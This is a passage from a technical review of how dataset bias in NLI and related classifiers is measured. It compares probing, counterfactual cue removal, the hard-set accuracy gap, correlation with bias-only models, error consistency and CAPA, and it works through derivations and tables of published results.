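All eight debiased models did better on HANS than the ordinary model, and the overlap was easier to read in all of them. The same happened on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, although the differences were small. Compression for negative words rose from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. Raising the exponent in debiased focal loss, which strengthens the debiasing, also made both kinds of overlap easier to read. Nine other linguistic properties, such as verb tense, became only slightly easier to read, so the effect seems fairly specific to the bias.

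Across models, the correlation between compression and the gain on the hard test was positive for six of the seven combinations of dataset and bias, ranging from 0.289 to 0.757, and was −0.257 for the seventh, negative words on MNLI. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none differs significantly from zero on its own at the 5 percent level (calculated from the published values). The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is stronger evidence.

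One possible explanation is that a model has to detect a cue to correct for it. The product of experts fits the training data best when the main model's probabilities are proportional to the true label probabilities divided by the bias-only model's probabilities. For a hypothesis with "never", the main model must therefore give contradiction less probability than it would after ordinary training, which it can only do if it detects the word.

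Debiasing doesn't always make bias more readable, though. On SNLI, confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs from 48.4 to 62.0 percent while compression fell from 4.6 to 4.2. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports that its method, DCT, makes several biases harder to read than ordinary fine-tuning does, while the other methods tested make them easier.

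### Information that a model holds but may not use

One objection to Mendelson and Belinkov is that a model can represent a cue without relying on it. A model must represent "never" to understand "The dogs never run", so a perfect reasoner would fail a test that required negative words to be unreadable from its representations. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that more readable bias is not necessarily bad. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) also found that models can encode linguistic properties incidentally, even when the task does not require them.

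In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits where few of the men are blond, so that sex is a misleading cue. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of hair colour and sex, was 43.9 percent with ordinary training and 86.3 percent with GroupDRO, a debiasing method that minimizes the loss on whichever group has the highest loss.

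They then froze each network except for its last layer and trained a new last layer on the biased data. Worst-group accuracy was 40.7 percent for the GroupDRO network and 40.0 percent for the ordinary one, and a probe could predict the person's sex from the GroupDRO network with 92.5 percent accuracy. When they instead trained the new last layers on balanced data, with a different optimizer, worst-group accuracy was about 79 to 84 percent. The same representation can thus support a heavily biased classifier or a much less biased one. Deng and colleagues point out that neither the probe nor the new last layer shows that GroupDRO's original classifier uses sex.

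These internal measures do show a risk for anyone who retrains the model. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that pulls together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. Used with GroupDRO, the penalty lowered the probe's accuracy to 72.2 percent and raised worst-group accuracy with a new last layer to 64.1 percent. But the protection was limited. After 30 more rounds of ordinary training on biased data, in which the whole network was updated, worst-group accuracy was 44.4 percent with the penalty and 42.6 percent without it.

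A probe's accuracy also partly reflects its own capacity to learn, because a flexible probe may work out a property from scattered traces or memorize which words go with which answer. One check is a control task that assigns each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case where accuracy was 97.5 percent on the real task and 91.9 percent on the control, while the description length was 85,000 bits on the real task and 470,000 on the control. Compression is therefore a better measure than accuracy, and the low compression values for BERT with random weights suggest that the probes' own learning does not fully explain Mendelson and Belinkov's results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that probes can also pick up the wrong property, such as the format of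 a task.

One way to test whether a model uses some information is to remove it from the model's representations and see whether the answers change. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* describes an experiment of this kind by Elazar and colleagues. They repeatedly removed the directions from which a linear probe could read a property, and found no correlation between how well a probe reads a property and how much the task depends on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the internal features that researchers extract from language models. Switching off a feature that is strongly associated with a behaviour does not necessarily have a large effect on that behaviour.

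Interventions can also mislead, because it is hard to know exactly what was removed. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) searched trained image classifiers for concepts that seemed to cause errors and suppressed them. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds, where the background is a cue for the type of bird, and by up to 10.4 points on CelebA, so the classifiers evidently used these concepts. But on CelebA the concepts correlated only weakly with sex (about 0.16 on average), so the gain doesn't show how much the classifier relied on sex.

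Searching for a direction that has the expected effect creates a more serious problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a model with one direction that distinguishes inputs by some feature and another that pushes the model towards a certain output. A search method can combine the two into a direction that, when changed, alters the output as if the model used the feature, even if the model never connects the feature to that output. In a test for dataset bias, such a search could suggest that a model relies on the word "never" when it only represents it.

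### Switching from a known cue to a hidden one

A model's behaviour is more direct evidence of reliance if researchers control the cues. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets, each with two planted cues. They debiased models against one cue, which they treated as known, and left the other as a hidden cue.

Three of the tasks use pairs of sequences of ten numbers. A model has to decide whether the first sequence has the greater first number, whether its first five numbers have the greater sum, or whether either of these sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The known cue is an added "1" or "2" that correlates with the label, and the hidden cue is a match between the last or second-to-last numbers of the two sequences. The other three tasks use sentences and test synonyms, logical expressions and pronouns that take common sense to resolve.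 In the synonym task, one sentence might say that what a group hates most is "the sickness", and the other that it is "the illness". Replacing "hate" with "like" or "love" gives the known cue. The hidden cue is whether both sentences start with the same phrase, such as "What we think".

Ravichander and colleagues trained BERT normally and with three debiasing methods: reweighting, the product of experts and confidence regularization. The bias-only model used for debiasing was given only the known cue. They measured how often each model's answers agreed with each cue on data where the cues were independent of each other and of the task. A model that ignores a cue agrees with it about 50 percent of the time. The table gives the measured percentages.

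| Task | Known cue, ordinary | Known cue, product of experts | Hidden cue, ordinary | Hidden cue, reweighting | Hidden cue, product of experts | Hidden cue, confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 98.6 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| Greater sum | 97.8 | 49.9 | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Divisibility | 97.9 | 50.2 | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 |
| Synonyms | 90.2 | 49.5 | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
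| Logic | 84.7 | 49.5 | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 |
| Common sense | 92.4 | 47.7 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

Product of experts and reweighting removed nearly all reliance on the known cue, but both increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, in several cases until it determined almost every answer. Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent across methods. That is too strong, because confidence regularization increased reliance on the hidden cue in only three tasks. Confidence regularization was also less effective against the known cue, which still matched 68.3 percent of the answers in the common-sense task.

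This is likely because the known cue had predicted most of the labels, so an ordinary model gained little from learning anything else. Once debiasing stops the model from relying on that cue, the hidden cue is the next easiest thing to learn, especially if the task itself is too hard. On test data without either cue, every model was about 50 percent accurate on divisibility and common sense, no better than guessing. The largest gain from debiasing on any task was 2.5 points.

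Even with the hidden cue removed from the data and only the known cue left, debiased models couldn't learn the hard tasks, and their accuracy on divisibility and common sense stayed close to 50 percent. Debiasing did help on tasks BERT could learn. For example, reweighting raised accuracy on the greater-number task from 86.7 to 95.5 percent. When Ravichander and colleagues added more wrong labels to the synonym data, the ordinary model and the one trained with confidence regularization relied more on the known cue, while the other debiased models relied more on the hidden cue.

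These artificial datasets have only two cues, so the size of the effect may not carry over to SNLI or MNLI. The switch itself happened with both BERT and a stronger model, DeBERTa-large. So when the gap and the correlation are computed with a bias-only model for the known cue, low values can correctly show that a model relies little on that cue, even if it answers almost entirely by another one.

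### Changing only the cue

On real data, researchers can't make a cue independent of everything else, but they can edit it. A counterfactual test changes the cue in an example without changing the correct label, then checks whether the model's answer changes. In the couch pair, for example, "on a couch" could become "on the grass". The dogs are still running and the pets are still sitting, so a different answer suggests that the model relied on the couch. Contrast sets also edit examples, but usually in ways that change the correct answer.

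A counterfactual test can find reliance that the gap misses. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and two labels, and the cue points to the correct label in 700 pairs (the easy set) and to the wrong one in 300 (the hard set). In each set, a model ignores the cue in 90 percent of pairs and gets 90 percent of those right. It follows the cue in another 5 percent and chooses the label opposite to the cue in the remaining 5 percent, perhaps because debiasing has made it overcorrect. Its accuracy is 86 percent on both sets, so the gap is zero, but switching the cue to point to the other label would change its answer in 10 percent of pairs.

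On the easy set, the model gets 567 pairs right without the cue and 35 by following it, for a total of 602 of 700, or 86 percent. On the hard set, it gets 243 right without the cue and 15 by doing the opposite of what the cue suggests, for a total of 258 of 300, also 86 percent. The accuracy gap is zero, and so is the correlation with the bias-only model's outcomes. If someone then reverses the cue in every pair without changing the correct label, the model changes its answer in the 50 pairs where it followed the cue and the 50 where it did the opposite, which together make up 10 percent of the test. Its accuracy is still 86 percent, so one has to compare the answers pair by pair to see the reliance.

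In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the whole process, starting with the search for cues. They gave the large language model GPT-4o examples from MNLI without their labels, and it generated 625 candidate surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks a pair for the pattern. Statistical tests reduced these to ten that reliably predict a label.

Next, Ravuru and Srivastava screened the ten cues on examples where the cue and the correct label conflict, such as pairs with a negation that are not contradictions. A model that relies on negation should wrongly answer "contradiction" on many of these. But every model sometimes makes this mistake, so they compared the error rate with a control rate from examples without the cue. If a model answers "contradiction" for 12 percent of the conflicting pairs and the control rate is 6 percent, only the 6-point difference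 can be due to the negation.

All ten cues passed this screening for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the higher rate doesn't prove reliance, because conflicting pairs may differ from the controls in other ways. To test for reliance, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the cue. Code checked that the cue was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the correct label without being told the expected one. The researchers counted a cue as confirmed if removing it lowered the probability of its associated label by more than 3 points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

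| Cue | Associated label | Edited pairs | Average change for BERT (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | −15.0 | Both models |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 188 | −13.2 | Both models |
| Shared words over 40 percent of all different words | Entailment | 141 | −11.4 | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 93 | −11.1 | Both models |
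| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 152 | −8.6 | Both models |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | Contradiction | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Is" or a similar word in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
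| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −7.4 | Neither model |

Of the ten cues that passed the screening, the edits therefore confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The three cues confirmed only for BERT are good evidence that a comparison on fixed examples can overstate reliance, since removing them changed RoBERTa's probabilities by less than 3 points. The cue that failed for both models is less convincing evidence, because its average change is larger than that of two confirmed cues, and a test with only 27 edited pairs could easily have missed a real effect. Ravuru and Srivastava nevertheless think BERT ignores it.

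An edit may also change the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 had clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as when "never" had become "rarely". All the original pairs had the label associated with the cue, so a model should give that label a lower probability when an edit changes the correct answer. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, a perfect reasoner would show a fall of 10 points, more than the 7.9 for negation. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are safer evidence, since both models were tested on the same edits.

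The edits also usually change more than the cue. GPT-4o has to rewrite much of a sentence to leave two shared words or fewer, and the result may be unusual or harder to understand. It also removed several cues at once when they occurred together, so the change measured for a single cue is an upper limit on that cue's effect, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. A useful control would be to reword the same examples while keeping the cue. If rewording alone changed 4 percent of the answers and removing the cue changed 10 percent, about 6 percentage points would be attributable to the cue.

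Averages can hide reliance here as well. In the example with 1,000 pairs, removing the cue would lower the associated label's probability where the model followed the cue and raise it where the model did the opposite, so the changes could cancel out. Counting changed answers or averaging the absolute changes is safer.

A counterfactual test also can't show whether a cue is a bias. On film reviews, removing words such as "excellent" while keeping the review positive had almost no effect, and the test confirmed none of the 13 cues it covered. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words are part of what the task measures. But in a dataset of toxic online comments, derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect of any cue, and removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. Insults are surely part of what makes a comment toxic, so BERT may largely be using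 the evidence correctly.

When Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the edits on debiased versions of BERT, much of the reliance remained. The product of experts reduced the average effect of the confirmed cues by 52 percent, with large differences between runs, and raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 63.8 percent. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on data that balances cues and labels, reduced the effect by 62 percent. But it also lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on the matched MNLI test and from 62.1 to 37.9 percent on the worst combination of label and negation. A small counterfactual effect therefore doesn't guarantee a good model, since a model that gave every pair the same answer would show no effect.

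## Whether the gap and the correlation are separate evidence

Asael and colleagues treat a high correlation ρ with the bias-only model as evidence of bias in addition to the gap. If ρ is computed from right-or-wrong outcomes, it adds no evidence beyond the gap and the two models' accuracies, because they determine it exactly.

### From the gap to the correlation

Let *a* be the tested model's accuracy, *b* the bias-only model's accuracy, and *h* the tested model's accuracy on the hard set, which consists of the bias-only model's errors. The gap Δ is then *a* − *h*. Hard examples make up a share 1 − *b* of the test, so the tested model's correct answers on them make up (1 − *b*)*h* of the test. The rest of its correct answers, *a* − (1 − *b*)*h*, are on examples that both models get right. If the two models' outcomes were unrelated, this share would be *ab*. The difference is the covariance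 of the outcomes:

cov = *a* − (1 − *b*)*h* − *ab* = (1 − *b*)(*a* − *h*) = (1 − *b*)Δ

A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which here are √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)). This gives

ρ = Δ × √((1 − *b*)/*b*) / √(*a*(1 − *a*))

For example, a bias-only model might get 700 of 1,000 test pairs right. The tested model gets 660 of the 700 easy pairs right and 240 of the 300 hard ones. Its accuracy is 90 percent on the full test and 80 percent on the hard set, so Δ is 10 points. Both models are right on 660 pairs, 30 more than the 630 expected if their outcomes were unrelated. The covariance is therefore 0.03, which equals the hard set's share of the test (0.3) times Δ (0.10). The correlation is 0.22.

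ρ is zero exactly when Δ is zero, and the two always have the same sign. If sampling error makes Δ small, it makes ρ small too. The easy-hard difference isn't separate evidence either, since it equals Δ/*b*.

The two measures can still rank models differently, because the conversion depends on accuracy. On SNLI, the standard T5 model has a gap of 7.80 points and a debiased model by Stacey and colleagues has a gap of 9.47, so T5 looks less biased by that measure. But T5 is 92.8 percent accurate and the other model 79.4 percent, so the formula gives T5 a correlation of 0.21 and the other model 0.17, which makes T5 look more biased. This reversal isn't new evidence about either model, because the same excess of errors on hard pairs produces a higher correlation when a model makes fewer errors overall.

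The gap and the correlation estimate the same quantity even in the experiment with artificial tokens, where Asael and colleagues calculated Δ without a hard subset. That quantity is *d*, the model's accuracy when the token is right minus its accuracy when the token is wrong. Because examples get misleading tokens at random, *d* should be about the same whether the test tokens are biased or random. The gap is then about *d* × 2*p*/3, where *p* is the strength of the bias, and ρ on random tokens is *d* × √(2/9) / √(*a*(1 − *a*)).

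### Comparison with the published values

Asael and colleagues describe ρ only in words, so we need a numerical check to see whether the formula applies. For the overlap bias, the calculation below uses their overlap-only model's 56.32 percent accuracy. For SNLI, it uses the official hard set's share of the test set, 33.2 percent.

| Bias and model | Δ (points) | ρ, calculated | ρ, published |
|---|---|---|---|
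| Overlap, standard | 6.73 | 0.173 | 0.171 |
| Overlap, fine-tuned generative | 4.89 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Overlap, generative | −1.88 | −0.034 | −0.043 |
| SNLI hypothesis-only, standard | 9.74 | 0.237 | 0.271 |
| SNLI hypothesis-only, fine-tuned generative | 4.09 | 0.084 | 0.09 |
| SNLI hypothesis-only, generative | −2.36 | −0.037 | −0.025 |

The first two rows match almost perfectly. The third is off by 0.009, a little more than the variation between training runs would explain, because the gap's standard deviation of 0.4 points corresponds to about 0.007 in ρ. The bias-only models also varied, averaging 9.37 percent on the overlap hard set with a standard deviation of 8.3, although the run that defined the set must score zero on it. If Asael and colleagues used a different run to compute ρ, an exact match would be a coincidence.

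Their reference values also suggest that ρ compares outcomes. The model that always gives the most common label has a small but defined correlation in every case, including 0.016 for the overlap bias. Its correlation would be undefined if ρ compared labels, because a constant answer has no variance, but its outcomes vary because it is right on about a third of the examples. A correlation between the probabilities that two models give to the correct label would also be defined, but there would be no reason for it to match the formula to within 0.002. This reading of ρ is still an inference, though a fairly safe one.

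The SNLI values fit less well because Δ and ρ refer to different bias-only models. Gururangan and colleagues defined the official hard set by fastText's errors, whereas Asael and colleagues used their own, more accurate hypothesis-only models. The calculated 0.237 is the standard model's correlation with fastText. If the published 0.271 is its correlation with the hypothesis-only version of BART, the formula implies a gap of about 12.1 points on a hard set defined by the hypothesis-only model's errors, compared with 9.74 on the official hard set. Asael and colleagues had to make a hard set for the development set, and the standard model's gap there was 11.90 points. The match is even worse for MNLI (0.18 calculated and 0.223 published for the standard model), but there the accuracies and correlations also come from different examples.

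A correlation with a second bias-only model provides some new information, because a stronger model can pick up cues that fastText missed. That information comes from the second model, so calculating another gap on the second model's errors would be just as informative.

### Agreement and error consistency

Agreement, the share of examples on which two models give the same answer, isn't a function of the gap, but a low value is hard to interpret. A perfect model agrees with a bias-only model that is 70 percent accurate on 70 percent of examples. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the trained model and the bias-only model are both right on 660 pairs and both wrong on 60. If they give the same wrong label on half of those 60, their agreement is 69 percent, so the trained model, which has a gap of 10 points, looks slightly less biased than a perfect one.

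Splitting agreement into its parts shows what it adds:

agreement = *ab* + (1 − *b*)Δ + (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*)*r*

The first two terms together are the share of examples that both models get right. The last term is the share on which both give the same wrong label, and *r* is the proportion of the tested model's errors on hard examples that repeat the bias-only model's wrong label. Only *r* adds new information, because everything else in the formula can be calculated from the accuracies and the gap.

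Error consistency corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces, but it leaves out *r*. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to compare people with image-recognition networks. The observed overlap is the share of examples on which two models are both right or both wrong. The overlap expected by chance is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

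The numerator is twice the covariance, so κ is another version of the gap:

κ = 2(1 − *b*)Δ / (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*)

For the standard model and the overlap bias, κ is 0.13 and ρ is 0.17. The two are equal when both models have the same accuracy, and otherwise κ is closer to zero.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that a difference in accuracy between two models also limits how high κ can go. With accuracies of 86.44 and 56.32 percent, the maximum is 0.34 (calculated from the definition), so a value of 0.13 is not as small as it looks. If only one model is perfect, κ is zero whatever the other's accuracy.

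Klein and colleagues also offer a more intuitive reading, in which the tested model copies the bias-only model's outcome with some probability and otherwise is right or wrong independently of it. κ equals the probability of copying when the two models have the same accuracy, and otherwise equals that probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracies. Solving their equation for the probability gives Δ/*b*, the easy-hard difference, which is 12 percent for the standard model and the overlap bias.

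But with three labels, two models can give different wrong answers to the same example, and κ still counts them as consistent. A high κ also doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues call similar errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for that, and give the example of two sorting algorithms that always produce the same list by different steps.

### Counting different wrong answers and probabilities

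Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, make this criticism of error consistency and of correlations between outcomes. They calculate that two models that are always wrong in different ways have a κ of 1. They propose Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which has the same form as κ but replaces both kinds of overlap.

To get the observed agreement on an example, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each label and adds up the products. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA uses the average over all examples. With *k* labels, the chance agreement is

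*m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)/(*k* − 1)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct label. The second term assumes that unrelated models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels.

One can also calculate CAPA without probabilities by giving each model's answer a probability of 1. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the chance agreement is then 0.63 + 0.03/2, or 0.645. If 30 of the 60 shared errors have the same wrong label, the observed agreement is 0.690 and CAPA is 0.13. If 54 of them do, CAPA rises to 0.19, while the gap, ρ and κ stay the same. On a two-label test such as HANS, each item has only one wrong answer, so the choice of wrong answer adds no information and CAPA without probabilities reduces to error consistency.

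A model's probabilities can show reliance that its answers do not. Suppose the bias-only model and an ordinary model both give the couch pair a probability of 0.90 for contradiction and 0.05 for each other label. Their observed agreement on this pair is 0.815. If debiasing lowers the ordinary model's probability of contradiction to 0.40 and raises the others to 0.30 each, the observed agreement falls to 0.39, although the model's answer is still "contradiction".

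However, a general loss of confidence has a similar effect. In the version of the example where 30 errors match, averaging the tested model's probabilities with one third for each label would lower CAPA from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing any answers. CAPA also combines shared correct answers with shared wrong ones, so a change in it doesn't show which changed. Reporting *r* by itself, next to the gap, is more informative for measuring reliance on a cue.

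### Errors that repeat the cue's label

Suppose the correct label of a hard pair is "entailment", but the hypothesis contains "sleeping", so the bias-only model answers "contradiction". A tested model that gets this pair wrong can answer "contradiction" or "neutral". If it chooses between them at random, it will repeat the bias-only model's answer half the time. If the word "sleeping" misled it, it will answer "contradiction".

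This offers a way to test what the gap means. Assume that the whole gap comes from copying: on a fixed share of pairs the model gives the bias-only model's answer, and on the others it does equally well whether the pair is easy or hard, with wrong labels chosen at random. The copied share is then Δ/*b*, and the expected value of *r* is

*r* = 1/2 + (Δ/*b*) / (2(1 − *h*))

In the example with 1,000 pairs, this is 86 percent, or about 51 of the 60 errors. If hard pairs are more difficult and the cue plays no part, the expected number is 30. If copying explains the whole gap, the published accuracies give an expected *r* of 88 percent for the standard BART model on SNLI and 67 percent for the fine-tuned generative model. The observed values of *r* would show how much of each gap copying could explain, but they can't be calculated from the accuracies or the published correlations.

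A value below one half would suggest that the model uses the cue in reverse, avoiding the label the cue points to.

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) gives an example of errors that lean towards the cue's label. It includes a set of contradictions based on antonyms, in which the two sentences share many words. The possible wrong answers are "entailment", which word overlap suggests, and "neutral". Averaged over four models, "entailment" accounted for 86.4 percent of the errors on the matched version of the set and 87.6 percent on the mismatched one. The figure for individual models ranged from 67 to almost 100 percent. Word overlap is a plausible explanation, but a model that mistakes an antonym for a synonym would also answer "entailment", even if it ignored overlap.

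As this case shows, one half is not always the right baseline, since models may choose one wrong answer more often than the other for reasons unrelated to the cue. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often pairs of language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, the average was 60 percent, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Some of this may come from shared biases, but any model would be more likely to choose a wrong option that is nearly right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a separate baseline for each question, based on how often other models give the same wrong answer to it. Something similar would work for NLI if the other models were known not to rely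 on the cue, but such models are hard to find.

The existing measure of shared wrong answers also needs adjusting for NLI. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) propose misclassification agreement, which is Cohen's κ for the labels that two models give on the examples both get wrong. They found many pairs of image classifiers with high error consistency and low misclassification agreement, and others with the reverse, so misclassification agreement captures something that error consistency does not. But its estimate of chance agreement ignores that neither model's answer can be the correct label on these examples. With three equally common labels, that estimate is one third, whereas unrelated wrong answers coincide half of the time. The measure would therefore be 0.25 for unrelated errors instead of zero. With the 16 classes in one of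 their image collections, it would be only 0.004.

Wrong labels in the test are a more serious problem. If the couch pair is wrongly labelled "neutral", a perfect reasoner's correct answer counts as an error that matches the cue's label. A high *r* can therefore come from reliance on the cue or from mislabelled pairs, while a value near one half suggests that neither is the main source of the gap.

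An artificial cue avoids both problems. If the wrong label that the token indicates is chosen at random, it will be the more tempting wrong label only half of the time. It will also be the true label of a mislabelled pair only half of the time. The baseline is then exactly one half, and any reliable excess shows that the token influenced the model's errors. Asael and colleagues could have calculated this from their experiment with random tokens.

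### Correct answers that depend on different words

On easy examples, shared errors can't show whether the tested model relies on the bias, because two models that are both right always give the same label. Yet these examples account for most of the agreement between a good model and a bias-only model, including 660 of the 690 shared answers in the example with 1,000 pairs. Whether this agreement reflects reliance depends on how the tested model arrived at its answers.

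Debiasing by reweighting assumes that when a biased model solves an example, the main model would solve it the same way. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021) tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*. They took examples that both models got right and removed words to see which ones each model's decision depended on. In about 32 percent of these examples from MNLI, the two models relied on different parts of the input. In FEVER, the share was close to half when the biased model was TinyBERT, a very small version of BERT. Human judgments on a sample largely agreed with the automatic ones.

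So for roughly a third of the easy MNLI examples, an answer shared with the biased model is poor evidence that the main model used the same cue. The main model may still have relied on a different bias in these examples, and it may have solved examples in the other two thirds properly. Both models' answers to the couch pair may depend on the word "couch", for instance, but the main model may also have used the fact that running dogs can't be on one.

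### Publishing each model's answers

Settling whether ρ is a correlation of outcomes, and measuring *r*, requires the correct label, the tested model's answer and the bias-only model's answer for every test example. A list of hard examples isn't enough, because it shows which examples the bias-only model got wrong but not which wrong labels it gave. Goel and colleagues ask researchers to release predictions for each example along with benchmark scores. Kim and colleagues could compare hundreds of language models because two public leaderboards provide each model's answer to every question.

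The same data would show how precise the measures are. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing as many examples as the test contains, with repetition allowed, recalculating the measure, and repeating this many times. The middle 95 percent of the results give the confidence interval. In their simulations, the interval for κ was still about 0.2 wide with 400 examples. Intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so on SNLI's 9,824 test pairs it would be about 0.04 wide. A ρ of −0.025 is then hard to distinguish from the 0.005 of a model that always gives the same label.

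SNLI has enough data to estimate *r*. The standard BART model gets about 618 of the 3,261 hard pairs wrong, so the standard error of *r* is about 2 percentage points near one half. That is easily precise enough to distinguish the 88 percent expected from copying from the 50 percent expected from difficulty alone. The generative classifier gets about 875 hard pairs wrong, and its gap and correlation are both slightly negative. If well over half of its errors repeated the hypothesis-only model's label, there would be reason to doubt that it is unbiased, at least until someone had checked those pairs for wrong labels.

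## What besides an absence of bias can make the values low

Given the two models' accuracies, the gap Δ determines the correlation ρ, so when either is zero, the other is too. Both can be zero because the model ignores the cue, but also because it is bad at the task, overcorrects, or uses a cue that the hard set doesn't test. A very accurate model also has a small gap, whether or not it relies on the cue.

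### Weak models

A model that guesses at random among three labels is right on a third of the easy pairs and a third of the hard ones, so its gap is zero. A model that always gives the same answer has a gap close to zero. Vu and colleagues counted 3,368 entailments, 3,237 contradictions and 3,219 neutral pairs in the SNLI test set. Calculated from these counts and those for the hard set, the gap is −1.9 points for a model that always answers "contradiction" and 1.8 points for one that always answers "entailment".

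Replacing a share of a model's answers with random guesses shrinks its gap by the same share. Such random errors account for less than a third of the difference in gap between the standard BART classifier and the generative one, which is 20 points less accurate on SNLI. Lowering the standard model's accuracy from 90.78 to 70.80 percent would require replacing about 35 percent of its answers with guesses. Its gap would then fall from 9.74 to about 6.3 points, while the generative classifier's gap is −2.36.

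A value can also be low because the model is too weak to have learned the cue. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, tested BERT on NLI without any training on the task, by having it fill in "yes", "maybe" or "no" between the two sentences. It scored 42.0 percent on MNLI. On HANS, where word overlap always suggests entailment, it was right on 57.5 percent of the entailed pairs and 53.1 percent of the non-entailed pairs, so it looked almost free of overlap bias. After fine-tuning with 512 examples, the largest of their small-sample settings, it still scored only 61.4 percent on MNLI, but it already scored 100 percent on the entailed HANS pairs and 0.1 percent on the non-entailed pairs.

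### Highly accurate models

A model that makes few errors can't have a large gap, because there aren't enough errors to produce one. As before, let *a* be the tested model's accuracy, *b* the bias-only model's accuracy and *h* the tested model's accuracy on the hard set. Its errors on hard pairs make up (1 − *b*)(1 − *h*) of the test, which can't be more than its total error rate, 1 − *a*. Therefore

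1 − *h* ≤ (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

The gap is *a* − *h*, or (1 − *h*) − (1 − *a*), so

Δ ≤ (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*) = (1 − *a*) × *b*/(1 − *b*)

The gap reaches this limit when every error is on a hard pair. On SNLI, where *b* is about 0.67, the limit is twice the error rate. A model with 99 percent accuracy can't have a gap above 2 points, even if the cue causes every error. Asael and colleagues describe gaps of up to 3 points as low, so by that standard no model this accurate could count as biased. Such a model's correlation with the bias-only model also couldn't exceed 0.14.

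The table applies the limit to published SNLI results. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracies and the size of the hard set.

| Model | Full | Hard | Gap (Δ) | Highest possible gap | Errors on hard pairs (percent of all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 69.4 | 15.3 | 30.8 | 66 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 72.7 | 13.8 | 27.2 | 67 |
| BERT | 90.53 | 80.53 | 10.0 | 19.1 | 68 |
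| BART | 90.78 | 81.04 | 9.7 | 18.6 | 68 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 92.80 | 85.00 | 7.8 | 14.5 | 69 |
| BERT, debiased focal loss | 89.57 | 83.01 | 6.6 | 21.0 | 54 |
| BART, fine-tuned generative | 86.30 | 82.20 | 4.1 | 27.6 | 43 |

The gap falls by half from DAM to T5, but about two thirds of each model's errors are on hard pairs. If errors were equally likely on easy and hard pairs, the share would be one third. So the gap shrinks because the models make fewer errors on both easy and hard pairs, and the table doesn't show that the cue causes a smaller share of T5's errors than of DAM's. The cue may not cause many of either model's errors, since natural difficulty and wrong labels can also concentrate errors in the hard set. Debiasing does lower the share of errors on hard pairs, to 54 percent for BERT and 43 percent for BART.

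The share of errors can fall without any debiasing, because random errors dilute it. If guesses replaced 35 percent of the standard BART model's answers, the share would drop from 68 to 40 percent. Dilution can't be the whole explanation for the two debiased models in the table, because their accuracy on hard pairs is higher.

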